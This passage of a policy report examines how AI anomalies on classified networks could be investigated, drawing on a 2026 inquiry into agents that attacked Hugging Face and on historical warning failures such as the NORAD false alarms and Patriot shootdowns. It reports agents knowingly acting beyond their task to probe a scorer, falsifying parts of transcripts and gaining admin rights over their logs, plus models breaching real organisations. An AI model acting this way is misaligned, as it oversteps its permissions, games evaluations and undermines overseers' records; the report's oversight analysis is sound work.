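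The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July, and others used a flaw in the company's systems to get inside the next day. About 700 agents took part. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators never learned, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that the company already had.

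The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and full chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They set out to answer seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions.

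Fortune (2026) first reported in late July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an effort to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

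| Reason found in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get into the scorer or learn about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever was available | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

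The model classified the scorer as the main reason in about 60 of the 100 cases, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main reason in about 30. The investigators warn that they did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and that the two reasons were often hard to tell apart.

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often wrote that an action was outside their task, so the agents had not simply misunderstood their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. At least one agent refused to join for this reason, but such refusals were rare. An official classifying the incident would therefore call it competent action outside instructions rather than a malfunction.

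### How sure the investigators were

The investigators were much surer of what the agents did than of why they did it. They traced a sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts. These falsifications were obvious tests of a technique for fooling the scorer, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

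The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts because most were extremely long. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to describe the attackers' conduct too charitably. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident they would have detected one.

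Another weakness of the finding about motive is that it depends on chains of thought that may have been incomplete. However, the agents' actions support the finding. Some set up programs that would report how the scorer ran after they submitted their work, which makes sense only if they were trying to learn about the scorer. The agents also showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, although they put great effort into altering the record of their actions. The investigators suspect that OpenAI's policy of avoiding training on the reasoning may explain this. If so, a developer that abandoned the policy could lose the evidence that such an inquiry depends on.

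OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models but did not otherwise pay for the investigation. It chose the dates, could remove confidential material from the report, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators said they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but stood by their conclusions.

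The inquiry did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had seen agents use similar message boards in training since May, but the inquiry did not cover that period either. The report therefore explains what the agents were trying to achieve, but not why a model trained to be useful would attack another company to achieve it.

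### What an inquiry on a classified network would need

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry by independent investigators should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. This could take weeks or months. On a classified network, the investigators would first have to assemble what OpenAI already had in one place.

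Explaining an agent's unexpected behavior would first require complete records. If an agency's log contains only the analyst's question and the agent's answer, nobody can tell how the agent got into a closed compartment. The log would have to include the agent's reasoning, its commands and the time of each one. OpenAI could not supply exact times for most actions within the limits of the inquiry, so the investigators had to estimate them. The agency should also store the log on a separate system. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied its agents' message board for the investigators, the agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them edit it.

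The agency would also need to preserve the exact version of the model that misbehaved. OpenAI had locked away the research model for safety after the incident, so the investigators could not query it. An agency could inadvertently lose the same ability if its contractor installed an update after an incident.

Analysis on this scale takes a lot of computing power. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services in six days. Investigators on a secret network would need an AI model the agency had approved for it, preferably from a different developer than the model under investigation. An approved alternative with enough spare capacity may not exist at level 7.

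If an AI agent entered six classified compartments, it would leave evidence in all six, and an investigator would need access to each. Few people have both that access and the skill to study a frontier model. The developer holds the training records outside the classified network, and its researchers may not be allowed to learn what the agent did. In a joint team, cleared investigators could describe the behaviour in general terms to the developer's staff, who would search for similar behaviour in training.

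Somebody would also have to decide what the team could examine and publish. OpenAI had that power in July, and a secret agency would have it too, backed by the law on classified information. An inspector general could set the questions instead of the programme's managers. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the attack, which outsiders could compare with OpenAI's account. When an agent breaks into a compartment on its own agency's network, there is no outside victim to publish a second account.

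Most anomalies will be far smaller than this. To investigate the agent that used a stray password, technicians could repeat the test 200 times with an invented password, varying the wording of the task. If the agent used the password in 60 runs, they would still not know why, but they would know enough to restrict its permissions and warn every other unit using the agent.

### Explain first, or test and watch

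People who accept that AI models are opaque disagree about what follows. Some argue that a government should not use a system for serious decisions until it can explain the system's output. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made an influential version of this argument in 2019. She distrusts explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, because they can misdescribe what it does. She would instead use models simple enough for a person to follow. With orderly data, such as criminal records, a short list of rules can predict about as well as a complicated model.

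This approach would suit some military tasks. A program that forecasts when a truck will need a new engine could use a few rules about age, mileage and past repairs, and a mechanic could see at once if it had misread the mileage. Responsibility is another reason to use the approach, since a commander who must answer for a strike ought to be able to say why the target was chosen.

Nobody has a simple, interpretable model that can summarise intercepted calls or carry out research as an agent. If the department demanded an adequate explanation of every output, it would have to take frontier models off its classified networks. Some critics would welcome that, but the department would reply that its adversaries will not do the same.

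The other response is to accept that a system is opaque and judge it by how it performs. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this view in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they knew from experience and trials what it did. United States policy is closer to this approach. NSPM-11 calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and a system can be all four without being explainable.

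The comparison with medicine is fair but limited. Unlike aspirin, an AI model may be updated every few weeks, may recognise that it is being tested, and may be targeted by foreign intelligence services looking for ways to make it fail. Doctors also report side effects long after a drug has gone on sale, and regulators collect those reports because trials miss rare harms. An agency that uses a system it cannot explain has to collect reports of unexpected behaviour in the same way. It needs them more than an agency with an explainable system would, because it has no other way to discover what the tests missed.

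The second response is weakest here in practice, since some of the Pentagon offices that GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems. Monitoring also has to cover tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but the attack came from a test in which the company had reduced its safeguards. OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought more closely and create a central office for incidents. An armed force that tests agents before fielding them would have the same reason to monitor those tests.

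A House bill would write parts of this approach into law. Under the AI INSIGHT Act, which Representative Matt Van Epps introduced in November, agencies would identify the AI agents on their networks, limit each one to the access its job requires, monitor what it does and be able to shut it off, according to ExecutiveGov. None of these steps requires an explanation of the model. They would work equally well on a secret network, but the bill covers federal civilian systems.

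The department could combine the two responses. It could require readable models where a mistake could kill someone and they work nearly as well as opaque ones, and use opaque models elsewhere with tight permissions and complete logs. For frontier models, testing and monitoring are currently the only option, so an agency that neglects this work has neither form of assurance.

### A national board to investigate AI incidents

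When monitoring reveals something serious, the organisation responsible usually investigates itself. OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood, but another company could choose not to invite outsiders. On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act to create a permanent investigator. The bill would establish a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks.

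The board would examine major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, determine their causes and recommend ways to prevent others. It could open a case only by majority vote and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* adds that the bill has rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material. The board could not regulate, enforce rules or assign liability.

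That last limit could make the board more effective. Engineers have less reason to hide a mistake if they know that a finding cannot be used to fine their employer. Military mishap investigators promise witnesses confidentiality for similar reasons. But a company could still be sued over facts the board made public, so its lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible.

A rival bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create an investigative board with the power to subpoena witnesses. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the board would have five members with fixed terms, no more than three from one party, and its own engineers and forensic experts. It would also study near misses. Johnson points out that AI companies currently control the scope, terms and timing of outside inquiries, as they did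 with METR's. A subpoena would help most when a company is reluctant to cooperate.

Neither proposal is well suited to an anomaly on a military network. The ROOT CAUSE Act covers cyber incidents, so it probably would not apply to a model that invented an intercepted call or a program that missed vehicles under snow. A board inside CISA would also have to persuade the Defense Department or an intelligence agency to admit its staff to the relevant compartments. Markey's board could examine AI-led hacks that affect federal information systems, but the right to summon witnesses does not establish a need-to-know. In such a case, a small group of permanently cleared investigators, whom either board could lend to an inspector general, would be more useful than the board itself.

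An administration can also quickly abolish an office inside Homeland Security. The department, which oversees CISA, had a Cyber Safety Review Board that investigated major intrusions until the Trump administration abolished it in January 2025, ExecutiveGov reported. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish, though the President could still leave its seats empty.

Like the defence bills, the ROOT CAUSE Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The incoming Democratic majority may prefer a board with stronger powers. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported on 2 December that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over hacks by the companies' AI agents. But Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, so a bill with subpoena powers would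 need Republican votes.

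## Whether warnings have reached the people who needed them

Investigation boards, commanders, committees of Congress and foreign governments can examine only the failures that somebody reports to them, so it matters whether past warnings about complex systems arrived in time and led to repairs. The public record has three well-documented older cases and several from 2026. None of the older systems contained a modern AI model, but each was too complicated for most of the people who relied on it to understand, and in each case somebody knew of the fault or could have found it.

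### The missile alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, collected data from satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to the command post of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers joined the lowest, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other senior people joined the next, and the President joined only the highest, which nobody had ever called.

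On 9 November 1979, test data got into the live warning system and caused a false alarm. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles that no sensor had detected. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later wrote to President Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. A conference at the middle level concluded in under six minutes that the alarm was false. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters still took off, as did the aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard.

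Carter received a short written explanation the following week and Brown's full account about 12 days after the alarm. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) told his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the longer version added very little. It is less clear whether the White House heard anything during the alarm itself. Robert Gates, who later became Defense Secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski described being woken at three in the morning and coming within a minute of calling Carter. That account is second-hand, and Brown's memo does not mention such a call.

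Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. On 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice entered the system as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In one case a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and in the other an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. No forces reacted, partly because everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice. Brown's staff wrote to him about both events by 7 March.

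NORAD had seen the danger of testing software on its live computer before the November alarm. When Senator Gary Hart asked why this was allowed, officers told him they had recommended a separate machine, but their request had failed for lack of funds. The warning had therefore reached people who could act on it. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The centre began operating on 29 September 1980, almost 11 months after the alarm.

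By then a different fault had appeared. On 28 May 1980 SAC's screen showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Early on 3 June the screen showed two missiles, then 200, and SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's staff saw nothing unusual because their screen got its data by another route, and they had no way to see what their computer was sending to everyone else.

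The alert lasted about 33 minutes. Technicians installed a program to catch the error, but it did not work when the error returned on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. Brown sent Carter a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the next day. Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip that put the digit 2 into messages where there should have been zeros. NORAD switched to a backup computer and later added a display of its outgoing messages. Under most conditions, new instructions required SAC's duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds from satellites and radars before alerting the crews.

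Brown and the two senators found it reassuring that people had caught the computers' mistakes before anyone did anything irrevocable. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, was more critical. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that officials blamed a chip or a tape and overlooked organisational problems, and that the same alarm during a Soviet missile test or a crisis could have had much worse consequences. The evidence supports both views, because officers judged each alarm correctly within minutes but the system kept producing new ones.

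The officers could judge so quickly because satellites and radars sent some data directly to all four command posts, so they could check NORAD's analysis against what the sensors had detected. An analyst who reads an AI model's summary of an intercepted call may have no direct feed like this. She could listen to the recording, but she would have reason to only if she already doubted the summary.

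GAO had been warning about NORAD's computers since 1978, objecting to fragmented management and to standard machines that did not meet NORAD's needs. GAO noted that the Air Force nevertheless accepted the deficient system in September 1979, and the false alarms followed within weeks. GAO did not claim to have predicted them. In 1981 it attributed them to procedural mistakes and insufficient checks on outgoing messages, faults that its earlier warnings had not identified.

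### What testers already knew about the Patriot

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The Patriot operators' radar had shown what looked like an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the operators sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no answer and fired, as their rules allowed. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

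The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly. The board called this "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same problem. It was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the problem permanently.

The main problem here was a failure to act on the fault, rather than a failure to report it as in the invented case of the harbour radar. People who ran or watched the exercises had seen the fault repeatedly, but nobody with the necessary money and authority made sure that someone fixed it. A database of AI anomalies could fail in the same way if no named official had to respond to its entries.

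The board also criticised how the Patriot worked. The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. A crew that doubted its screen might have had trouble checking with anyone else, because batteries shared little data with other air-defence systems and some had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters.

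By July 2003 an Army centre had circulated a briefing on the Patriot friendly-fire incidents, before investigators had released any reports, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing did not explicitly state the causes, but it is still a useful precedent for AI because other units can take precautions before anyone has a full explanation.

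By December 2004 the U.S. Army (2004) had reported changes in hardware, software and tactics. The science board wanted the military to repair the friend-or-foe system and give operators more control over major actions. Those changes address the causes the board identified, but they came after three airmen had died.

### The court that had the wrong description

A warning can also reach its recipient but be wrong. From May 2006 a secret court allowed the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, which showed who had called whom but not what they said. Papers filed with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) quote the court's main condition, that the agency could search the archive for a number only if there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to specified targets.

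The NSA kept an "alert list" of telephone numbers of interest, which it automatically compared with new records. The agency had told the court that the numbers on the list met the required standard, but most did not. On 15 January 2009 the Justice Department told the court in writing that the government had been searching the records improperly.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, blamed a misunderstanding. According to the declaration quoted in Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV*, the agency's lawyers and staff in its operations directorate had reviewed the same report without realising that they understood its terms differently. Neither group corrected the description because neither knew it was wrong. Judge Reggie Walton found that this had kept the government and the court from acting for more than two years.

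People often cite the declassified papers for the statement that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The NSA's later review is at least consistent with this, since the agency had to bring together technical, legal and mission experts and diagram the whole flow of data to make sure they understood how the system handled the records. If several offices each know one part of an AI system, an accurate report to Congress may require the same exercise.

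After the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned of the first problem, the U.S. government reported two more in late February in its *Notice of Compliance Incidents* (2009). In March the court barred the NSA from using the records except for listed purposes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government admitted in June that the NSA had put some search results into a database open to other intelligence agencies. In July the court ordered weekly reports on what the NSA shared.

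Regular reports had given the court false confidence, but it restricted the programme within about two months of learning the truth. GAO and the science board had no power to restrict the systems they criticised.

### AI incidents of 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

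Most of the delay came before OpenAI found out. That took between six and eleven weeks, depending on the date of discovery in August, and OpenAI then took between ten days and almost six weeks to tell Australia. The deadlines in the bills before Congress mostly run from discovery, so they could have shortened only the wait between discovery and notification. OpenAI would have needed to examine its agents' logs sooner to shorten the wait before discovery. In July, too, it did not at first recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

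OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer. The company disclosed this in late September, within hours of pausing the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The owners of those systems needed to be warned much sooner than the public, because they had to remove the package and check for damage. In late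 August Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

These incidents differ from the missile alarms, in which a false attack appeared on screens that officers were already watching. An agent that opens the wrong file may produce nothing that anybody notices. Both companies employ many people who understand their models, and they held most of the records of what the agents did. A military unit would probably take at least as long as they did to spot similar behaviour unless it checked its logs regularly.

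### The delays compared

The delays in the table have different endpoints because the cases did not all need the same warning. Some end when the recipient could act, and others when the public learned what had happened.

| Case | What someone needed to know | Who needed to know it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm of November 1979 | The attack on the screens was not real | Officers at the command posts | Under six minutes |
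| False alarm of November 1979 | What had gone wrong | President Carter | About 12 days for the full account |
| False alarms of 1980 | NORAD's computer was sending false missile counts | President Carter | Ten days from the first error, one day from the last |
| Patriot shootdowns | The friend-or-foe system often failed | Officials who could fix it | Exercises showed the fault before the war, but it had no robust repair by March 2003 |
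| Patriot shootdown of the Tornado | Why two airmen had died | The British public | Almost 14 months |
| NSA telephone records | The alert list broke the court's rules | The surveillance court | More than two years |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare | An agent had opened non-public files | Australian government | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents and U.S. government sites | Agents had probed the sites | The public | Weeks or months |
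| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Models had breached real organisations | The public | Up to about four months |

The delay was shortest for people who were on duty, had an independent source of information and expected to act within minutes, and longest for overseers who depended on a written description. This does not prove that commanders are better recipients of warnings than courts, because their tasks were different. The officers had to decide whether missiles were coming, while the court had to discover that a routine report was false.

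### What the cases mean for each view

Supporters of the chain of command can point to the missile alarms. Duty officers resolved them without waiting for a review board, and the White House sometimes heard about them quickly. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon falsely reported a launch. Two days later, Odom informed Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was unknown and might remain so. Officials therefore did not have to explain a fault before reporting it.

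But details can get lost before a warning reaches senior officials. After the June alarms, Bartholomew (1980) of the State Department told the Secretary of State in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* that each alarm had lasted about three minutes. SAC's alerts had lasted about 33 and 17 minutes. Bartholomew may have meant only the time before officers recognised the error, but the Secretary could easily have underestimated how long the bomber crews had been ready to take off. A standard report with the start and end times of each alert would have prevented this.

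The strongest argument for dedicated officials is that they would keep records. Before June 1980 nobody recorded when NORAD's computers or communications equipment sent false information, though spokesmen estimated that it happened two or three times a year. An official who counted these errors might not have predicted the faulty chip, but could have told the commander how often the equipment failed and whether failures were increasing. This argument is weaker for the Patriot, because the forces already knew about its fault, so an official who collects reports also needs a way to make somebody respond to them.

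Review before fielding would have helped only if the reviewers had insisted on repairs. GAO had criticised NORAD's computers before the Air Force accepted them, and exercises had exposed the Patriot's weakness before the war. The Patriot appears to be exempt from senior review, but for weapons that need it, the approving officials could require a list of known faults, with a deadline for fixing each one and a person responsible for it. The officials would then have to decide openly whether to field a weapon with a fault still on the list.

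Congress did not catch any of the older faults as they happened. It mainly helped by asking questions afterwards that the services had not answered in public. Hart learned about the rejected request for a test computer by visiting NORAD, and the Senate inquiry published in October 1980 revealed that nobody had been recording equipment errors. The surveillance court had stronger powers but no better view of the system. Overseers who read reports would therefore benefit from occasionally visiting the operators, comparing a few logs with the official description, and asking an engineer to explain any difference.

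The investigation of the faulty chip supports the view that developers should hear about failures. Hart and Goldwater describe how Honeywell audited the computers it had installed, Texas Instruments examined the chip for tarnish, and Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, helped identify it as the cause. NORAD could not have done all this as easily alone. But telling developers about anomalies does not ensure that anyone is watching for them. In 2026, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agent that opened the Medicare files, and it still took weeks to notice.

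Other governments have often learned late or from somebody else. When Brezhnev complained to Carter on 14 November 1979, he was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed top American leaders of the false alarm at the time. The US government did not reply until 4 December, when it called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had thought the Soviet concern reasonable and warned his superiors about "complacency" over false alerts.

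Allies fared only somewhat better. American diplomats briefed NATO on 28 November, but according to Sagan they gave a false reason for the fighters' launch. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that, after the Tornado shootdown, British investigators had difficulty getting American technical data in a usable format. This was one of two reasons the investigation took a year. Since two close allies could not easily exchange data about a missile that had killed British airmen, they should test the exchange of data on AI faults before they need it.

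### What secret failures leave out

The 2026 incidents happened outside classified systems, and companies disclosed them. They show how long developers can take to notice and report their own agents' behaviour, but not how long an intelligence agency would take. An agency might be faster because it restricts and records access to files more strictly, or slower because fewer people may look at the records.

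The known cases are also a poor sample. Historians learned of the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 only when declassified documents revealed it in 2012, although Brown had told Carter within ten days. The public learned of the NSA's false description in 2013, more than four years after the court did. Only the summary of the science board's classified report on the Patriot was public. A failure that nobody wrote down, or that an agency still keeps secret, cannot appear in the table.

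Successful warnings on classified networks may be missing too, so nobody can use these cases to calculate how often warnings arrive or to rank possible recipients by success rate.

Official accounts of the same event can also disagree about who took part. GAO listed 6 June 1980 among the occasions when NORAD's alarms led to a conference of senior officers. Yet the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, says that officers handled the alarm below that level. If investigators cannot settle who joined a conference about a possible nuclear attack, they will have to guess at much more from a short log entry about an AI agent.

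The older faults were easier to investigate than a frontier model's behaviour would be. Even so, NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure of November 1979, and Brown told Carter in July 1980 that the suspect chip would not fail again under test. Engineers could still separate the test computer, check outgoing messages and replace the chip. An AI agent may have no faulty part to replace, so the people who receive the warning may have to restrict or stop the agent before anyone knows why it misbehaved.
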